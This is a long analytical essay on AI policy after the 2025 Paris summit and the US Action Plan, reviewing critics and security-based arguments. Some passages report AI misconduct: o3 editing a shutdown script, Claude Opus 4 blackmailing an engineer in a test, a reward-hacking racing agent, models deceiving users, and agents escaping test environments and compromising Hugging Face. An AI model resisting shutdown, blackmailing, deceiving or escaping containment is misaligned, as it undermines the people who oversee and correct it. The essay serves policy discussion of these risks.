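Timothy B. Lee (2025) made the larger claim in his headline, *The world is giving up on AI safety*. Judging that claim requires knowing what the summits were for. The Bletchley summit produced the declaration, the safety report and a promise of more summits, and it gave companies a place to present and compare their safety plans. In Seoul, companies agreed to define the level of risk at which a model would be too dangerous to release without further safeguards. Governments were supposed to build on those thresholds in Paris but did not.

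Mowshowitz thought this harmful partly because, he insisted, the AI race is a stag hunt. People often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other side does. In a stag hunt, hunters who all stay at their posts catch a stag, which they all prefer to a hare, but a hunter who expects the others to leave does better to go after a hare. The hunters can cooperate without enforcement as long as each trusts the rest.

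If AI is like this, a summit can do damage without repealing a single rule, because it leads everyone to expect a race. Mowshowitz thought DeepSeek's success in January had already had this effect. People decided that somebody was defecting, so cooperation was over, although he thought DeepSeek had not fully caught up with the American companies and would struggle to get enough good chips. The argument depends on companies and governments preferring a careful world to winning alone. Sean Thomas, who believed that whoever built superintelligence first might rule the world, described something much closer to a prisoner's dilemma. If he was right, the summits were never likely to restrain anyone for long.

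Some cooperation also continued. The summits were to continue in India, though Frank Hersey (2025) judged in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* that their subject had become competition between nations. Chinese experts came to Paris to call for joint work on AI risk, and China had set up its own AI safety association. Ó hÉigeartaigh reported that the British and American safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI models, were still working together.

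He is unusually frank about his own side. People in AI safety had arrived in Paris expecting other participants to respect the process begun at Bletchley, even if priorities shifted. "They were wrong," he wrote, and he included himself among those who had underestimated how fast politics was changing. He advised them not to try to win back the summits, because an event that tried to cover faster AI development, extreme risk, diversity and present-day harms would do none of them well.

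Instead he wanted separate, narrower channels for security risks. Britain and the United States could test frontier models together and bring in allies later, while a country such as Singapore, on good terms with both China and the West, could carry ideas between them. He thought rivals might begin with the danger of criminals or terrorists using powerful models against infrastructure, since China, Britain and the United States all have far more to protect than such groups. He also thought Washington would accept this more readily because it would require rules for only a few advanced models, not the whole economy. The proposal is politically realistic, but it leaves out most of the countries it would affect.

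Even Mowshowitz, who wrote that hopes for international coordination were "utterly collapsing", did not think all future cooperation was dead. He thought crises and more capable models might force leaders to reconsider quickly. Wildeford expected a reversal too. He observed that the consensus about AI had been different in each of the previous four years, and predicted that it would be different again in 2026. These expectations make "the end of AI safety" look more like a description of February 2025 than a forecast, and several of these writers seem to have meant it that way.

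### Oversight at home

Casey Newton's technology newsletter, Platformer, covered American policy in *America's new AI safety plan is "let's see what happens"*. Looking back in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* (May 2026), Newton said he had objected to "dangerous negligence". Negligence is a narrower charge than hostility to safety. It means that the government had a duty to find out what powerful models could do and chose to wait. James Pethokoukis favors roughly the same policy, which he calls "proactionary".

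In Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, from early 2025, Newton disclosed that his boyfriend worked at Anthropic, a company that has been more supportive of safety rules than most of its rivals. He also disclosed that he co-hosts a podcast at The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright. His co-host is Roose, and the notes for their episode *A.I. Accelerates in Paris + Can A.I. Fix Your Love Life?*, recorded after the summit, mention a "conspicuous lack of action on the safety front". These ties don't make either columnist wrong, but two of the best-known critics of the summit talk to each other every week, so their views are not independent.

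Mowshowitz was more specific about what the country had lost. After Bletchley and Seoul, the main protection against dangerous models was a set of voluntary promises by the companies. By his account, every major Western developer had published a safety framework, a document listing the dangers it would test for and what it would do if it found them. Wildeford counted this as a success of the summits, although Mistral had not produced the framework it promised in Seoul. Mowshowitz was less impressed. He thought Microsoft's framework was better than expected but saw nothing to stop the company's managers from bypassing it, and he thought Meta's showed disdain for the whole exercise.

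He argued that voluntary promises work only if there are few enough companies to hold responsible, the companies are willing to cooperate, outsiders can see what they are doing, and the government is ready to step in if they break their word. Biden's order had provided some of that visibility. With the order revoked and California's Senate Bill 1047 vetoed, the government no longer had a basic right to know about the largest training runs, and he had no faith that the Trump administration would intervene.

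This is the best argument in the group that the revocation mattered even though the order had required only information. A government that doesn't know what companies are building can't tell when to act. But Mowshowitz was describing the loss of a legal duty, and some oversight survived without one. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in the same month that official testers in Britain and the United States still had important work to do on frontier models before release. So in February 2025 it was too early to say that domestic oversight had ended, though it now depended on the companies' goodwill and on an agency whose future was uncertain.

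Mowshowitz also worried that the chance to legislate replacements for the old rules calmly might have passed, at least in Washington. He thought that if Congress or the president acted later, it would probably be after a crisis, with poor information and too few officials who understood the technology.

Parmy Olson of Bloomberg Opinion made the same point in a column reprinted by the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald (2025). She recalled that thousands of people died on the roads before seatbelts became mandatory in the 1960s, and thought Vance's call to put growth first "would sound ludicrous if the topic were health care, aviation or social media". She wanted governments to turn the promises made at Bletchley and Seoul into requirements, so that companies would have to run safety tests before releasing a system and share the results. She also wanted a deadline for binding international law,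 and further audits for systems whose abilities passed set thresholds.

Her comparison works well for aviation and medicine, where companies must show regulators that a product is safe before selling it, yet still innovate. It works less well for social media, which American law regulates lightly, partly because politicians gave growth the priority that Vance wanted for AI. Regulators also know fairly well what to test for in aircraft and drugs, while AI testers are still working out which measurements would predict a disaster, so a mandatory AI test could reassure people without protecting them.

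Olson's example of AI going wrong is an odd choice for her argument, because it is the kind of small harm that Pethokoukis's approach handles well. A Washington Post writer asked a version of ChatGPT to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for $31 without permission. Olson admitted that this was far less serious than an electricity grid failure, but used it to show that such errors can happen without warning.

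### Vance's caveat

Anyone who says that Vance abandoned safety needs to explain his remark that not all safety concerns "go out the window". Mowshowitz quoted the sentence immediately before that remark but left the remark out, and he told his readers that Vance was against trying to ensure human survival. This is an unfair account of the speech, because Vance said nothing of the kind.

Mowshowitz objected to Vance's phrase "things that could be conceived of as dangerous, things like AI" because it treats the danger as something people imagine. Vance had just told a story about holding the Marquis de Lafayette's saber. According to the transcript in Roll Call, he described such weapons as "dangerous in the wrong hands" and wonderful tools in the right ones. Mowshowitz thought Vance could picture AI going wrong only if the wrong people got it first.

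That reading fits the rest of the speech. The threats Vance named were thieves, censors and authoritarian governments, all people misusing a tool. A saber does nothing until somebody picks it up, but the Bletchley signatories had also worried about systems that their own makers could not control. Keeping AI in American hands does not help with that problem, and building AI faster may make it worse. So Vance could sincerely say he still cared about safety while leaving out the danger that mattered most to these writers.

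His remarks about work suggest the same. Vance said that AI "will never replace human beings". Wildeford asked what evidence he had, since one would expect machines that do everything people can do, better and more cheaply, to replace them. Mowshowitz concluded that Vance did not really believe AGI was coming. If so, the caveat committed him to little, because someone who expects only useful tools can promise to keep them safe without planning for anything else.

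Robert Wright, in his NonZero Newsletter, focused instead on the opening of the speech, where Vance said that people at such conferences are often "too risk averse" and that AI calls for "precisely the opposite". Wright observed that the opposite of being too risk-averse is being insufficiently risk-averse, or reckless. Vance surely meant boldness, so this is partly a joke about careless wording, but it also shows how little Vance said about where boldness should stop.

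The administration gave the caveat little prominence afterwards. At the next summit, in India in February 2026, Michael Kratsios warned against focusing on "safety and speculative risks", according to Transformer's *The White House's risky war on the Utah AI bill*.

Wildeford's response was the most generous, and probably the most persuasive to readers who had liked the speech. He agreed with Vance that AI could bring a new industrial revolution, that the most powerful systems should be built in the United States, that Europe regulated technology too much, and even that optimism was better than trepidation. But he objected that optimism does not remove AI's risks, and that a government worried about AI-enabled cyberattacks or biological weapons needs tests, thresholds and response plans. Vance's caveat included none of these, and Wildeford was waiting to see whether the Action Plan would.

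## Critics who did not miss the safety framing

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wanted governments to test AI models for some of the dangers that worried Wildeford, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Yet the Paris summit pleased him, and about two weeks later he explained why in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025), an essay for the online magazine Tech Policy Press. The title is a reply to Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI. Tegmark had complained that the summit "guillotined" the process that began at Bletchley.

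A larger group of critics attacked the Action Plan in July as a favor to the technology industry. They wrote mainly about jobs, electricity, consumer protection and corporate power. MacCarthy thought policy would be better without the safety framing, but most of these critics treated its loss as irrelevant.

### MacCarthy's case against "AI safety"

MacCarthy began with the history of the phrase "AI safety." In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments. Two months later hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. By his account, politicians were embarrassed to endorse these fears but afraid to dismiss them. They adopted the term because it was vague enough to cover practical problems, such as cybersecurity and disinformation,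 while placating people who feared extinction. He thought the compromise failed because the phrase had always suggested machines escaping human control.

MacCarthy thought the press had missed the main news from Paris. Most reports were about innovation defeating regulation, but he saw the lasting result as a chance to "once and for all marginalize" existential risk, the danger that AI destroys humanity or permanently takes control from it. He even regretted that the United States and Britain had refused to sign the closing statement, since their signatures would have helped to do this. Wildeford and Mowshowitz disliked the statement partly because it left out the risks that MacCarthy wanted governments to stop discussing.

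He did not want the government to leave companies alone. The risks he considered real included amateurs using AI to make chemical or biological weapons, new kinds of cyberattack, and disinformation that combines text, images and video. He also included bias, which he wanted developers to deal with in the model instead of passing it on to the businesses that use it. He praised the British and American safety institutes for jointly testing OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release in late 2024. He thought their work was sound but their name made them seem preoccupied with extinction. Britain had just renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and he approved. He ended by wondering whether the American institute would survive Trump's review of Biden's policies. It did, and in June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

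### Whether the argument needs catastrophe to be unlikely

Of the three dangers in Biden's order, MacCarthy kept weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks but dropped models that evade human control. He still accepted some catastrophic risk, since a biological weapon could kill millions of people, but he rejected the scenario in which an AI system does the damage without anyone intending it.

In February MacCarthy gave almost no reason for thinking this unlikely, beyond calling it "far-fetched" and comparing it to science fiction. He gave his reasons in July, in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), where he accepted much of what the safety advocates believed. He explained the alignment problem, the difficulty of giving an AI system goals that match what its developers want. In one case, developers rewarded an agent for collecting points in a computer racing game, and it learned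 to go around in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. The damage stays small with a narrow system like this, but a much more capable system with a badly specified goal might resist people who tried to stop it. MacCarthy wrote that developers would eventually have to solve this problem if they wanted to build such systems, but he thought they had plenty of time.

He based this on several signs that progress was slowing. Larger training runs were bringing smaller improvements, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was only modestly better than its predecessor. In a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. He also saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. This last claim mattered most, because the usual explanation of how general intelligence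 could quickly become superintelligence is that AI systems would improve AI.

Events soon made "speculative" a poor word for the problem of control. By late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of the leading laboratories' research. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had all disclosed serious "containment failures" (LawAI, 2026) within weeks, and in August 2026 the Institute for Law & AI co-hosted a discussion of them. An agent that breaks out of a restricted test environment is still a long way from threatening humanity.

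The argument might not need a forecast. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an earlier version of the same case, argues that the further ahead people try to see, the less they know, until planning becomes impractical. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published on the website of the research group fast.ai, recommends concentrating on "the things we can study, understand and control", while building institutions that could respond to new dangers as people learn more about them. On this view, catastrophe could be fairly likely and still be a poor guide to policy, because officials can't test a system that nobody has built, though they can test today whether a model helps a novice make a nerve agent.

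This is a better argument than MacCarthy's, though it supports less than he wanted. Testers can look for early signs of a control problem in existing models, such as deception or skill at AI research, and the joint tests of o1 measured how well it could do AI development. Not knowing whether the danger will arrive also doesn't show that it won't. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues for taking these concerns seriously even if they are probably unfounded. It quotes Stuart Russell, who compared hoping that the danger never arrives to driving toward a cliff and counting on running out of gas. This uncertainty is a poor reason to halt the industry, but it is a reason to keep some people working on the problem, and MacCarthy himself thought research on misaligned models should continue.

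His most persuasive point was political and does not depend on how likely extinction is. If the word "safety" makes useful testing look like science fiction, officials can protect the testing by dropping the word. But he also called existential risk a distraction from real dangers, and his own account of the history counts against that. Governments founded the testing institutes in late 2023, within months of the two public warnings about extinction. Those warnings seem to have helped create the institutions he admired, even if the association with them had become a burden by 2025.

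### The Action Plan as a gift to industry

Parmy Olson's July column for Bloomberg, which TechCentral in South Africa reprinted as *Trump's gift to Silicon Valley*, appeared the day after the Action Plan. Her best evidence was the administration's reversal on Nvidia's chip sales to China. In April 2025 the administration had stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chips there, which the company estimated would cost it $15 billion in revenue. It reversed the ban in mid-July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the White House. The administration then promised in the Action Plan to deny "foreign adversaries" access to American computing.

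Huang argued that if Nvidia didn't sell to China, Huawei would, and would spend the money on better products to sell to the rest of the world. He also argued that American sales would make foreign customers depend on American technology. David Sacks and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, adopted this argument. They may be right, but selling advanced chips to the main rival fits awkwardly at best with the dominance framing, and Olson concluded that Silicon Valley could now steer the White House. The chip decision is good evidence that Nvidia had a great deal of influence, but it doesn't show that lobbying produced the rest of the plan.

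Olson found other contradictions. The plan promised rigorous safety controls, although Trump had cut oversight of the most powerful models in January. It also promised to protect consumers while directing the Federal Trade Commission to roll back protections from the Biden years. The long-term harms she imagined were adults and children becoming addicted to artificial companions, and China using Nvidia's chips to overtake the United States. She had called for compulsory safety tests in February, but her July column mentioned the "AI doomers" only as a faction of wealthy technologists who, like the officials who wanted a harder line on China, had lost influence. She did not discuss whether they were right.

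In *Donald Trump Is Fairy-Godmothering AI* (The Atlantic, 2025), Matteo Wong described the plan as a bet. If AI brought prosperity and scientific discoveries, removing rules might bring them sooner. If it turned out to be a bubble, the administration was hastening the bust. Either way, he wrote, the nation was "in Silicon Valley's hands". A safety advocate would add a third possibility, that AI works extremely well and nobody can control it.

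Wong also noticed a favor that Trump had promised only in his speech. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google wanted the law to let them train models on copyrighted work without permission, an issue in more than 40 lawsuits since 2022. Trump took their side, saying that chatbots learn from books and articles as people do. Wong disclosed that The Atlantic was suing an AI company. He expected the policy to affect Americans' salaries, schools, air quality, electricity costs and doctors' offices.

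Critics who call a policy a gift to companies need to show what the public loses, because a policy can enrich companies and still benefit everyone else. Branch, Beller and Slocum (2025), all of the consumer group Public Citizen, gave the most detailed list of losses in *The Trump AI Action Plan is Deregulation Framed as Innovation*. They objected that the plan threatened the funding of states with "burdensome" AI rules but never defined the word, so states could not know which laws put their funding at risk. They also feared that a review of the FTC's existing investigations would weaken its power to protect consumers just as AI was spreading through advertising, finance and online shopping.

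Slocum directs Public Citizen's energy program, and the essay covers energy more fully than the other columns do. The plan would shorten environmental reviews for data centers. The order that Trump signed with it defined which facilities could get help in a way that, according to the essay, excluded wind and solar power. On that reading, a data center with its own gas plant could get a faster permit, but one that ran on solar panels could not. Biden had used the Defense Production Act to require safety reports. The essay notes that Trump could now spend $1 billion that Congress had provided under that law on data centers powered by fossil fuels.

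The three doubted that the plan's retraining programs would help much, since technology companies were already laying off people with computer science degrees. They also worried about voice-cloning scams, election disinformation, sexual images of children and biased hiring systems. The essay does not mention catastrophic risk. The phrase "existential threat" appears only in a quotation from Trump's order on "woke" AI, which applied it to diversity, equity and inclusion.

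The critics also complained that the Action Plan told NIST to delete misinformation and diversity from its guidelines on AI risk. This narrowed the official idea of AI risk, but not in the way MacCarthy had hoped. He had listed disinformation and bias among the real dangers, and the plan still supported research into keeping AI under control, which is much closer to the fears he wanted to marginalize.

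Other critics used similar language. In *Trump AI plan rips the brakes out of the car*, Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute said that "Big Tech got exactly what it wanted". Bloomberg's Dave Lee was still making this argument in December. In *Big Tech always gets its way with this White House* (2025), he accused the administration of putting Silicon Valley first instead of America, and thought voters might ask why it had paid so little attention to jobs. When the White House proposed a national framework for AI legislation in March 2026, Lee called it a blueprint for companies to carry on as usual and urged the states to keep passing their own laws (*The White House's AI Plan Is Anything But*, 2026).

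### Whether one set of rules can serve both concerns

The dispute over whether to focus on present harms or catastrophic risk predates all of these columns. Kamala Harris, then vice president, addressed it in a November 2023 speech on the sidelines of the Bletchley summit. According to AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, she called existential threats "profound" but said that threats already causing harm demanded action too. Some later critics also declined to choose between the two. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp said that they took long-term risks seriously. But they complained that arguments over whether AI would save or destroy humanity drew attention away from who was responsible for it.

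Safety advocates had already argued that the choice was false. Jan Brauner and Alan Chan were two researchers who had helped write the 2023 extinction statement and collect signatures for it. In their Time article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), they traced both kinds of harm to the same causes. One is that developers don't know how to make AI systems behave reliably as intended. Brauner and Chan cited an AI system used in health care that was supposed to direct care to the patients who needed it most. It used past spending as a measure of need, and because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, it discriminated against them. A far more powerful system with a poorly chosen goal could do much more damage.

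The other cause is competition with weak accountability, which rewards companies for releasing products before checking them properly. Brauner and Chan proposed independent audits, safety standards that apply before and after release, human oversight of critical decisions, and public monitoring of who uses large amounts of computing power. An auditor with access to a model can look for both racial bias and attempts to escape human control. They admitted that work on the two problems sometimes differs.

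Their argument is convincing for harms that come from a model's behavior, including most of MacCarthy's list and Olson's worry about children and artificial companions. It is weaker for other harms, because testing a model won't lower electricity bills or create a competitor to Nvidia. Costly tests might also strengthen the largest companies, as the theory of regulatory capture predicts. The choice of which systems to test matters too. Brauner and Chan's example of present harm was the Dutch tax authority, which wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud using AI risk profiles. A rule like Biden's, which applied only to the largest models, would not have covered that system.

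Still, some of the plan's critics wanted the same research as the safety advocates. Nicholas Garcia of Public Knowledge, which campaigns for consumers and open access to information, called the plan a "handout" to powerful companies. In the same statement, *President Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark, Calls for Action*, he praised its support for testing AI systems, understanding how they work and keeping them under control. He wanted the government to do more of this and to break up monopolies.

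It also matters who can see the results. In June 2026 Trump ordered a government group led by the National Security Agency to design a system for examining models for up to thirty days before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* (De Mooy, 2026) appeared two months later in Tech Policy Press, which had published MacCarthy's essay. Secret tests could catch a model that helps people build weapons, but a patient or job applicant who suspects unfair treatment needs evidence that people outside the government can examine.

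## Writers who restated AI risk as a matter of national strength

MacCarthy thought officials could protect useful testing by no longer calling it "safety". Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI, reached a similar conclusion in February 2025, although he worried much more about catastrophe. In *Emergency blog post*, which he wrote after Vance's speech in Paris, he suggested that security was in some respects "the new safety".

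Over the next year and a half, several writers similarly used *national-strength language*, meaning they argued for testing, security or research on AI risk because these make the country stronger, safer from rivals or more competitive. These new reasons can bring new allies, but they can also change which precautions seem worth taking.

### Security as "the new safety"

Brundage had come to Paris partly for a side event, the AI Security Forum, and he was pleased to hear Vance promise to protect AI and semiconductors from theft and misuse. Brundage assumed that "AI" meant model weights, code and secret training methods, because Vance named semiconductors separately. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot get the weights back.

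He expected security to last longer than safety as a political cause. He thought the government had neglected it for too long, and that it needed money early because secure chips and data centers take years to build. Security should also appeal to both parties because it isn't ideological. He had heard the same worry from people on the left, and he joked that only China and Russia wanted China and Russia to steal American AI. The test would be whether the administration acted, for example by writing security requirements into federal contracts.

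This is persuasive about theft but not about loss of control, and Brundage did not think security made safety rules unnecessary. He guessed that Vance might accept light rules aimed at the most extreme risks, since Vance had played down all the others, though he admitted he was reading between the lines. In response to Vance's suspicion of incumbents, he argued that executives had little to gain under Trump from warning about catastrophe yet kept doing it, and that the International AI Safety Report covered the same risks with what he considered good protection from industry influence.

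Dario Amodei combined the two concerns in the statement Anthropic published after the summit. He wanted governments to give more attention to chips, chipmaking equipment and cybersecurity to keep democracies in the lead. He also warned of AI's "growing security risks", including that terrorists might use AI to make weapons and that a powerful system might act harmfully by itself. He cited Anthropic research that found models can deceive their users and pursue unintended goals even after seemingly innocuous training.

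Amodei kept loss of control on the agenda by counting it as a security risk. He also wanted governments to enforce openness about companies' safety plans and help outside evaluators measure the dangers, which would have restored much of what Biden's reporting duty provided. He expected AI to resemble a new state full of highly intelligent people, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. This forecast suited an audience of foreign-policy officials, because even those who find machine deception hard to imagine understand what it means when a new power appears.

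Amodei's demands for leadership and for caution are harder to reconcile than the statement suggests. A lead over China gives developers time to be careful only if they are willing to give up some of that lead, and Amodei did not say how much. His company also benefits when chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors.

On Hard Fork, the podcast that Roose and Newton host, he tried a more personal appeal that could worry politicians even if they didn't believe in extinction risk from AI. The blogger Manton Reece (2025) quoted him as telling public officials to be careful what they said, because people would look back in 2026 and 2027 and some of those at the summit would "look like fools".

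### Britain's renamed institute

At the Munich Security Conference three days after the summit ended, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He also presented the change as good for the economy, as the title of the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* shows. The institute would study how people could use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and work with the defence ministry's science laboratory.

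Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with a list of things it would no longer do. Ten days later, he explained in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the new name described priorities the staff had always had and that other programs in his department dealt with bias. He also cited Bengio's report and asked Parliament to consider that dangers might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The Munich announcement had listed only misuse.

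Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which works on the social effects of data and AI, disagreed that so little had changed. In The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he said the government had previously promised to tackle a range of harms through the AI Safety Institute, and it was now unclear who would. According to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, he linked the new name to Britain's refusal to sign the Paris statement and saw a pivot from "safety" toward "national security".

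The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* raises a different objection. It reads the partnership with the defense laboratory as a move toward using frontier models in defense and national security, where their vulnerability to cyberattack would create new threats. The word "security" makes this shift easy because it covers both protecting people from AI and using AI to protect the state.

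Testing for the worst dangers does not seem to have suffered. In May 2026, according to The Week's opinion roundup *AI*, Parmy Olson called the institute "the best-funded AI vetting agency in the world" and said it was the only government agency Anthropic had trusted with Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. The people who lost from the change were those who wanted the same testers to look for discrimination.

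### Alignment research as a source of advantage

Brundage had used security to draw attention to some of the risks. Judd Rosenblatt argued that the control problem itself was an opportunity in his guest essay *AI Is Learning to Escape Human Control*, published in The Wall Street Journal in June 2025. Rosenblatt is the chief executive of AE Studio, which builds AI products and does alignment research, so he had a stake in the funding he was asking for.

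It begins with two experiments. Palisade Research, a nonprofit laboratory, gave OpenAI's o3 model a script that would switch the model off. In 79 of 100 trials, o3 edited the script so that it no longer worked. When the researchers told it to allow the shutdown, it still disobeyed 7% of the time. Anthropic told its Claude Opus 4 model that another system would replace it, and gave it invented emails suggesting that the lead engineer was having an affair. The model used the emails to blackmail the engineer in 84% of the tests.

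Rosenblatt wrote that o3 "rewrote its own code", which overstates the result, since by his own account it changed a separate script. Anthropic's test used a fictional scenario that its researchers had built. Still, both experiments are good evidence that ordinary training doesn't reliably produce a model that accepts being turned off.

Rosenblatt asked for a race to fund alignment research, where many safety advocates would have asked for slower development, because he thought the research was profitable. His main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. Before this method, he wrote, using AI was "like hiring a genius who ignores requests". Afterward OpenAI could turn the same model into ChatGPT, and the value of AI rose by trillions of dollars. He predicted that whoever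 makes the next such breakthrough will "dominate the entire AI economy".

The example shows that some alignment research makes money, but it doesn't show that the profitable kind solves the problem he started with. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude resisted shutdown in his examples, even though the companies trained them long after human feedback had become standard. Companies will pay for research that makes a product more helpful with or without government funding. Public money would do more for work with no obvious customer, such as finding out whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims.

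Rosenblatt told American readers that China already understood this. He wrote that Beijing had announced an $8.2 billion fund for "centralized AI control research". The amount matches a state-backed fund that China set up in January 2025 to invest in AI companies generally, so the fund is weak evidence of a Chinese lead in alignment. He also cited Baidu's Ernie model, designed to follow Beijing's "core socialist values", as a success. But that kind of alignment is obedience to a government, which Americans have little reason to welcome.

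If alignment is a race between countries, the one that finds a method for controlling AI should keep it secret to preserve its advantage. But an uncontrollable Chinese system could hurt Americans too, so someone who mainly feared loss of control would want to give China the method as soon as it worked.

### Two former officials

Officials had connected AI risk with national strength before Trump returned to office. In March 2025 the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein interviewed Ben Buchanan, Biden's former AI adviser. In the excerpt posted as *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*, Buchanan says the Biden administration was building a foundation for something its successors would have to address for the sake of national security, economic strength and prosperity.

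Klein was frustrated that people kept telling him perhaps the most transformative technology in history would arrive in two or three years, but were vague about what to do. By his account, the Biden administration had done very little to hold AI back and had asked companies only to share safety data, yet the investor Marc Andreessen and others who wanted faster development were furious. Klein asked whether the policy debate was "about anything" or just "the sentiment of the rhetoric."

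That question also applies to Vance's speech, since he attacked a mood more than any particular American rule, and to everyone who tried to restate the case for safety. If the original case had produced little more than voluntary tests and a reporting requirement, changing the language put few existing policies at risk. Buchanan answered that officials should be humble about acting before they understood what they were doing. He made an exception for chip export controls, which he thought were robustly good because they gained time. He also pointed to the AI Safety Institute as something the next administration could build on.

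By May 2026 Buchanan had more to propose and a Republican co-author, Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI. Compact's *AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'* credits Ball with writing the Action Plan and quotes him as saying that he "opposes literally almost all AI regulation". Their guest essay in The New York Times appeared under two headlines, *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren't Doing Nearly Enough* and *This Is What Should Unite the Right and the Left on A.I* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, carries the essay's opening under the second headline.

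The essay begins by saying that its writers belong to different parties but agree that AI "poses immediate risks to national security". They wrote that the United States was competing with authoritarian powers but had no strong plan to protect itself from the technology's "profound dangers". They expected AI to help design more powerful AI. According to The Week, they asked Congress for tighter controls on the chips China needs, and for age limits and parental controls to protect children. They also wanted mandatory audits of developers' safety claims by "independent expert bodies overseen by the government". AI Law Wiki (2026) adds that they urged the left and the right to keep catastrophic risk out of partisan fights.

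Mandatory audits go further than Biden's order, which had required companies to report on their own tests. So a former Trump official was using national security to support a stronger rule than the one Trump had revoked in the name of dominance. The change of language can't be the whole explanation, because Mythos had appeared a month earlier and, according to The Verge as quoted in The Week, had "spooked the national security apparatus". But Ball and Buchanan had an argument ready for people who were newly frightened.

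Ball soon complained about how the security agencies acted on their new interest in AI. In June 2026, by then working on policy at OpenAI, he warned on a podcast that a government monopoly on AI could lead to "very scary outcomes". He claimed that roughly 15 people were improvising AI governance and bypassing the civilian standards bodies, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (2026) reported. OpenAI has an obvious interest in limiting government control, but treating AI as a security problem does have a real drawback, which is that secretive agencies then expect to manage it.

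Treating AI risk as a matter of national strength also moves power from the states to Washington. In *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, Arnold and Amdur (2026) argued that Congress, not the states, must control a technology so central to national security and foreign relations. That makes sense for models that could help an enemy build weapons, but less sense for hiring software or chatbots for children, where several of the Action Plan's critics were counting on state laws.

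### One demand, three arguments

Suppose a columnist wants the government to require developers to test dangerous models before release. She could argue that a model might escape human control and kill everyone. She could argue that terrorists or a hostile state might use or steal the model, so the government needs to know what the model can do before they find out. Or she could argue that customers at home and abroad will buy more American AI if it has passed tests they trust.

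All three arguments support the test, but they support different policies around it.

| Argument | Policies it supports | Policies that drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | A pause in development; a treaty that also binds China | Measures whose main purpose is to get there first |
| Security | Protected model weights, export controls on chips, government testing | A pause or treaty that would limit American models too; publication of detailed results |
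| Competitiveness | Technical standards that win customers; public funding for research on reliability | A pause; costly tests for disasters that buyers don't expect |

The differences would become clearer if testers found that a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon and that it sometimes hid what it was doing from the people supervising it.

Someone worried about extinction would be most alarmed by the model's hiding. More training might remove it or might only teach the model to hide better, so they would want the developer to stop until somebody can tell which has happened. Other developers, including Chinese ones, are likely to run into the same problem, which is why this argument supports a treaty.

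A security official would probably worry first about the model being used as a weapon. She would keep it from the public and guard its weights, but she might also want her own government to use it, for instance to find weaknesses in an enemy's networks. If the model hid its actions, she would worry that it was unreliable or might have been sabotaged. If engineers seemed to have fixed that, she would have little reason to stop building more powerful versions in secret.

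A trade official would see the model as a product that needs repairs before it can go on sale. The developer can add filters that block questions about weapons, and customers may never notice that anything is hidden. The same reasoning can even be used against testing. If foreign competitors release untested models and customers buy them anyway, the tests add expense and bring no benefit.

A writer can combine these reasons, as Amodei did. Testing attracts broad support partly because people can back it without saying what should happen after a bad result.

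### What the security argument leaves out

A safety advocate could object that describing AI risk in terms of national strength neglects her two main concerns, accidents and international cooperation. This language focuses on enemies, so it does little to address an accident in an American laboratory. It also presents China as the danger, when preventing a global disaster may require China's help.

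Security arguments can cover some accidents. Amodei and Kyle both fitted loss of control into one, as did *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026), which treated advanced AI as a strategic national asset and used cases of AI systems breaking out of test environments to argue for independent oversight. LawAI recounts that in July, OpenAI agents had escaped such an environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Accidents of this kind have victims and resemble cyberattacks, which security officials already understand. Those officials are harder to interest in a failure that nobody has seen yet.

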